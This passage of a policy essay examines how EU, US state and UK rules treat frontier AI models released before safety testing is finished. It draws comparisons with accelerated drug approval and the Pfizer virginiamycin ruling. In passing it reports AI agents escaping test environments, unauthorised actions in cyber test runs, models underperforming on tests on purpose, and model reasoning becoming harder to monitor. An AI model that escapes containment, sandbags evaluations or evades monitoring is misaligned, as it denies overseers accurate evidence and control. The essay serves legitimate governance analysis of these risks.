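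The details are in the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, whose safety chapter Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted for the Commission. A developer can use the Code to demonstrate compliance with the Act, but following it does not conclusively prove compliance. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

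A signatory may release a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must hold the model back, restrict it or add safeguards, and then assess the risks again. This is a version of "withhold unless shown safe" in which the signatory sets the standard and judges whether the model meets it. However, it must include the criteria in its safety framework and approve the framework at least two weeks before the release.

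The developer also has to leave a safety margin for what it doesn't know. Samwald and colleagues mention several sources of uncertainty: the model may become more capable after the assessment, the tests may not have shown its full ability, and people may get around the safeguards. They don't say how large the margin should be.

Suppose the developer of the imaginary model Alder will accept the risk if Alder can do fewer than 10% of a certain kind of chemistry task, and uses the 95% upper bound as its margin. After 25 failures in a row the bound is still 11%, so under this rule the developer has to keep testing. It needs 29 failures in a row to get below 10%. But the Code also accepts qualitative estimates, such as a rating of "moderate", and a developer using them could rate the risk as low after 25 tasks as easily as after 40.

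The Code's standards for the tests are stricter, and appear in an appendix reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. A test must give accurate results in its own setting (internal validity), be a good guide to behaviour outside it (external validity) and be reproducible. Testers must bring out at least as much of the model's ability as the relevant attackers could, and reduce the chance that it does badly on purpose. They also need enough time, and the Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods. This is not a fixed minimum, but a developer would have to explain why a shorter test was enough. By comparison, AISI had spent only two or three days attacking Fable 5's final safeguards when it reported its interim results.

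An independent outside evaluator must also test the model, with two exceptions. One applies if the developer searched early for a qualified evaluator but found none. The developer must then count the missing test as additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The other exception covers models about as safe as an earlier one that already counts as safe. The new model's scores on up-to-date benchmarks must be no higher than the old model's, apart from negligible differences and minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. This saves work when a developer releases a smaller or slightly modified model. The comparison is much less reliable when both models score close to the maximum, because a large improvement would then barely change the scores. The Code also requires that the developer know of no other difference that could materially increase the risk, but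 a saturated benchmark can leave the developer unaware of one.

### Late reports and late tests

The developer normally has to give a full Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules, by the day of release. The developer may deliver the report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim version without delay and the AI Office considers that it is acting in good faith. The interim version can leave out the full test results, but it must justify the release in detail, describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and cover any major change in the overall risks.

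This allowance lets the developer submit paperwork late, but the developer must still finish the tests before release because Samwald and colleagues separately require a full risk assessment by then. For up to three weeks, though, the AI Office may have little more than the developer's own statement that the assessment is complete.

The duty to describe when the justification would fail could be very useful for unfinished tests. Anthropic did not say publicly which AISI result would lead it to take Fable 5 down. A Model Report could state that the case for release fails if testers get a jailbreak to work on long tasks. If that happened, the developer would have to update the report, reassess the risk, and withdraw or restrict the model if necessary. However, the public might never see the condition, because the Code requires developers to publish only summaries of their reports, and only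 as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

### The Commission's powers

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand documents and information from a developer. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, either because the information is insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk. Article 93 lets it request that the developer comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can request measures to reduce a risk only if its evaluation has given rise to a "serious and substantiated concern".

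The burden therefore shifts at release from the developer, which has to satisfy itself that the risk is acceptable, to the regulator, which has to substantiate its concern if it wants further safeguards. The regulator doesn't have to prove that the model is dangerous. Article 92 helps by letting the Commission produce the missing evidence instead of waiting for the developer. A commentator quoted by Webull notes that refusing an information request or blocking an evaluation is itself punishable. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

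Running evaluations takes staff. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had supported a total staff of 100 for the AI Office's safety unit alone.

In August the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 companies, its first regulatory move under the Act (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, later said it had asked the largest companies how they use outside experts to test their models and how they monitor the models after release. On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from test environments, including how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe (ECO, 2026, *Bruxelas volta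 a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*). The companies had reported incidents, but Virkkunen said the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission also asked how the two companies had changed their risk assessments, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. These are good questions to ask about inconclusive tests, because a developer that can no longer follow a model's reasoning should trust a clean result less. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who expect formal proceedings, possibly not until January, but a spokesperson confirmed only the information requests. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

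It is uncertain how far the Act covers the tests themselves. Punto Informatico reports that a Commission official told the press the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but would if a model escaped and affected the EU market. That is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own guidelines, which METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) quotes. Under those guidelines, a model's life begins with its main training run, and risk assessment is required throughout. The companies could point to the Act's exemption for research, but Bloomberg's sources suggest that an escape may itself show a failure to assess the risks of internal research. On the official's reading, a developer could plan a dangerous test badly without breaking the rules as long as nothing escaped.

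METR's document also describes how a company might carry out the duty of continuous assessment. Its hypothetical developer runs quick tests whenever the effective computing power used for training doubles. In an earlier example, a warning ability appeared at 100 units of computing power and the dangerous ability at 200, and a developer that tested at 60 and 240 missed the warning. Under METR's schedule, the developer would also test at 120 and detect the warning ability. It could still miss the warning if the dangerous ability appeared at, say, 115 units, before the test at 120.

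### American states and the federal government

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company assesses whether a model has reached a dangerous threshold and how it uses outside evaluators. With each new frontier model, the company must publish a risk summary that includes the results of these assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must also send summaries of the risks from its internal use of models to the state, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

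SB 53 does not require particular tests or set a limit on risk. If Alder's developer promised in its framework to run all 40 tasks before release, it would break the law by releasing the model after 25. If it promised only "appropriate testing", the same release would probably be lawful, as long as its summary did not mislead anyone about the missing tasks.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is broadly similar to California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have forbidden a large developer to release a model if this created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". A court might have had to decide whether releasing a model after an unfinished test was reasonable. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's and removed the ban, so the developer still makes that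 judgement.

Much of the federal government's testing depends on agreements with the companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord that the Associated Press described as a promise to "self-police". It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. An auditor could check whether a company finished its planned tests, but because the accord is voluntary, it gives nobody a legal right to stop a release if the company did not. The government can still intervene through other laws, as it did with the export controls on Fable 5.

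### Britain and the models that AISI did not test

AISI cannot block a model's release and has no legal right to see the model beforehand. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), citing a Financial Times article, reported that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. The UK Cabinet Office responded that AISI continued to work closely with Anthropic.

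An AISI test would have been valuable. In earlier cyber tests, the institute had recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and 17 of the actions involved the previous model, Mythos 5. Anthropic's own simulations suggested the new model behaved better, with severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80%. AISI could have checked that improvement independently while Anthropic could still change the safeguards before launch.

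Later that month, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their new models until American authorities had tested them. Kelly relays Politico's account of the request, which a senior American official described as the policy for every new frontier model. Neither company had confirmed the request when Kelly's article appeared. OpenAI continued some work with AISI, which published its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra in December.

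A missing test is evidence against a model only if developers are more likely to withhold dangerous models from testing than safe ones. Alder's chance of being dangerous was 5% before any test. If developers withheld dangerous models twice as often as safe ones, the developer's refusal to have Alder tested would raise this to about 9.5%. If the White House had asked every developer to withhold every model, the chance would stay at 5%. In both cases, it would remain above the 2.6% that a passed test would justify.

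A developer should therefore get no credit for a test that wasn't run, and should have to explain why it wasn't. A good explanation keeps the refusal from counting against the model, but it doesn't replace the missing evidence. Another qualified evaluator could supply some of that evidence, since the risk doesn't depend on whether AISI runs the test. Similarly, the EU's Code requires developers to count a missing outside test as extra uncertainty.

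Limited release is only a partial explanation for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 only to selected American organisations, but the generally available Fable 5.1 has the same underlying model. Once a developer releases a model in Europe, the Code requires the developer to give some outside evaluators free access to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe to an earlier one. If Fable 5.1 is on the European market, restricting Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations would not by itself satisfy that duty.

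The table compares the main rules for a developer whose test is unfinished on launch day.

| Place | What the developer must show | Standard | Effect of an unfinished test |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union, under the Code | That the systemic risks are acceptable | The developer's own criteria, with a safety margin | No release unless the developer finds the risk acceptable despite the gap |
| California, and New York from 2027 | That it follows its published framework | The framework, which the developer writes | Release is lawful if the framework allows it and the public summary is not misleading |
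| United Kingdom | Nothing specific to frontier models before release | None | The developer decides |

### Accelerated drug approval

Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had an accelerated approval programme, which lets drugs for serious conditions go on sale before the evidence is complete. A company can show that its drug affects a substitute measure, such as tumour size, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit, such as longer life. It then normally has to run a trial to confirm the benefit. The FDA can withdraw approval if the trial fails or the company does not pursue it diligently.

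A similar rule for AI would let Alder's developer release the model after 25 tasks, provided it finished the other 15 by a fixed date and withdrew Alder if the results were bad. This is stricter than the promise that "testing continues" because it sets a deadline and a consequence.

The drug programme shows how easily such a condition can weaken. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department found that 104 of 278 accelerated approvals still had incomplete confirmatory trials. Many of these trials were not yet due, but 35 of the approvals had at least one trial past its original completion date. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) examined 46 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA had granted accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, confirmatory trials had shown a benefit to survival or quality of life for only 20 of them.

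Withdrawing a drug's approval can be slow even when the test result is clear. The FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A large trial published in 2019 found that it did not work, but the drug remained approved until 2023.

A company has less reason to finish testing quickly once its product is on sale, and patients may not want to join a trial where they could get a placebo instead of a drug already available to them. Congress responded in 2022 by letting the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval, and by speeding up the withdrawal of approvals. An AI regulator could similarly allow an early release only if the remaining tests had already started, and the developer could name in advance the results that would lead it to switch the model off.

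The release rule used earlier shows when this would be reasonable. After two passed tests, Alder has a 1.3% chance of being dangerous, slightly above the 1% threshold. Suppose harm and benefit both build up evenly over a year and a third test takes two weeks. Releasing Alder during those weeks would cause expected harm of about 0.05*B*, where *B* is the benefit lost by withholding a safe model for the year. Waiting would lose about 0.04*B* in expected benefit. The difference is small, so an early release would be at worst a minor mistake if the test finished on time. But it would be a serious mistake if an attacker could do most of the year's harm in the first few days, which is a realistic concern with a universal jailbreak.

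That concern points to the largest difference between the two cases. Accelerated approval mainly relaxes the proof that a drug works, and a patient with a fatal illness can consent to that doubt and may sensibly do so. An unfinished AI safety test leaves doubt about harm, much of which would fall on people who never used the model and cannot consent to the uncertainty, such as the potential victims of a cyberattack.

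The substitute measures also differ, because doctors can compare tumour size with survival in past patients, but nobody has a record of AI-assisted nerve agent attacks to compare with failed chemistry tasks. A drug also stays the same for decades, so a trial that finishes three years late still helps future patients. Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 in less than three months, and a late result for the first model would have been little help in judging the second. The deadline for AI would therefore have to be weeks away. Conditional release also suits only models that the developer can still switch off, not those whose weights are public.

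### The Pfizer Animal Health judgment

The EU courts have dealt with the reverse situation, in which a regulator wants to stop a product before the evidence against it is complete. Farmers used to add the antibiotic virginiamycin to animal feed to make livestock grow faster. Officials feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass this resistance to bacteria in humans, which could make related medicines useless. In December 1998 the Council of the European Union banned virginiamycin in feed, although the EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had concluded that this use posed no immediate risk to public health. Pfizer, the only producer, challenged the ban.

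In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (case T-13/99), decided in September 2002, the Court of First Instance upheld the ban. It held that the authorities could act before science had fully demonstrated the danger, but not on a "purely hypothetical" risk, meaning conjecture without scientific support. They had to carry out as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allowed, and the data available at the time had to adequately support the existence of the risk. They could depart from their expert committee's opinion if they gave reasons of comparable scientific quality.

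The court also held that a regulator cannot demand proof of zero risk, since no product is entirely free of risk. The regulator has to make a political judgement about what level of risk is unacceptable for society, and then examine whether the evidence suggests that the product exceeds that level.

This is a useful way to sort claims that "we cannot rule it out". If nobody has tested whether a model helps with biological weapons, the claim is true but gives no scientific support for a ban. With Claude Opus 4, Anthropic had a trial result close to its limit and a warning from outside specialists. That evidence was inconclusive, but it would probably have been enough to show that the danger was more than conjecture. Article 93's "serious and substantiated concern" seems to set a similar standard.

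One weakness of the comparison is that both opponents and defenders of virginiamycin could study it. Scientists could collect bacteria from farms and hospitals, and Denmark had done much of the work behind its own earlier ban. By contrast, the developer of an unreleased AI model controls most of the evidence. If regulators needed scientific support before they could act, a developer could keep a risk hypothetical by not testing for it. The Commission's power to run its own evaluations reduces this problem, if the Commission uses it before a dangerous model has been on the market for months.

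The case is also about when a public authority may impose a ban, so it doesn't settle what a developer should have to show before releasing a model. The court could let the regulator act on partial evidence without deciding that a company must prove its product safe. Its ruling came almost four years after the ban. If a court took that long to review a precautionary withdrawal of an AI model, both the model and the tests would be long out of date, so the quality of the regulator's first assessment matters even more for AI than it did for animal feed.

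### Making developers disclose what counts as conclusive

Under all these rules, much depends on choices developers make about their own tests, including which result would settle the question and when to stop testing. Martino Lena argued in November 2026 that these choices are partly value judgements, because no scientific method can determine how much doubt is tolerable. Developers don't have to disclose that they made these decisions.

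Her example is OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra. The company reported that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor and less reliable as a guide, but released the model anyway and treated its underlying alignment as the main safeguard. The decision may have been right, but better measurements of monitorability would not by themselves determine whether alignment is an acceptable substitute for monitoring.

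She proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the points in a model's life at which developers make such choices. Each developer would have to place its decisions on the list and explain the principles behind them. The AI Office would not prescribe the answers, but it could compare companies and question one that regularly stops its tests much earlier than the others.

The Code requires developers to justify their criteria for acceptable risk, report the results of all relevant tests and keep a record of key decisions for the AI Office. They also have to hand over at least five random samples of a model's inputs and outputs from each test, which helps the AI Office judge the results for itself. But the Code doesn't explicitly require them to state, for each test, which result would count as conclusive and what would make them stop.

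That gap is worth closing, and it would take little paperwork. For Alder's chemistry test, the developer could file an entry like this before it began:

- Question: can Alder help an untrained person make a nerve agent?
- Planned size: 40 tasks in random order
- Rules the danger out: no successes in all 40, with no sign that Alder did badly on purpose
- Rules the danger in: three or more successes
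- Inconclusive: anything else, including an unfinished test
- Action if inconclusive: release only with the stronger safeguards

The timing of the entry is crucial because a developer that chooses its stopping rule after seeing the results can almost always find one that favours release. It can also repeat a test until the model passes and report only the last attempt. A regulator who had the plan from the start would see the failed attempts, or at least know to ask about them. The developer should be able to change the plan, because testers often discover a fault halfway through, but it would have to date and explain each change.

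Disclosure can weaken security. A public rule that three successes out of 40 lead to stronger safeguards is of little use to an attacker, but a detailed description of the tasks might help one. That description could also end up in the training data of later models, which might then recognise the test. Developers could give the full entry to the AI Office and publish a shorter version.

A more basic limitation of Martino Lena's proposal is that a company could comply by openly adopting a very weak standard. If Alder's developer announced that 10 failed tasks were conclusive, the AI Office would know this but could not object on the basis of the list alone. Martino Lena accepts this because she considers fixed safety standards unrealistic while the technology changes so quickly. That is a fair reason not to write one pass mark into law for every model, but it is less convincing for the few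 most serious dangers, where a regulator could at least set a minimum. For example, it could require that an unfinished test never be treated as ruling out that a model can help with a biological weapon.

Someone also has to check that the entries are true. According to Uuk's summary, an open letter to EU leaders points out that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify claims such as evaluation results. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading companies, according to Martino Lena. Such a team could confirm that a test stopped at the point set in the plan, which is much easier than establishing whether the model is safe.
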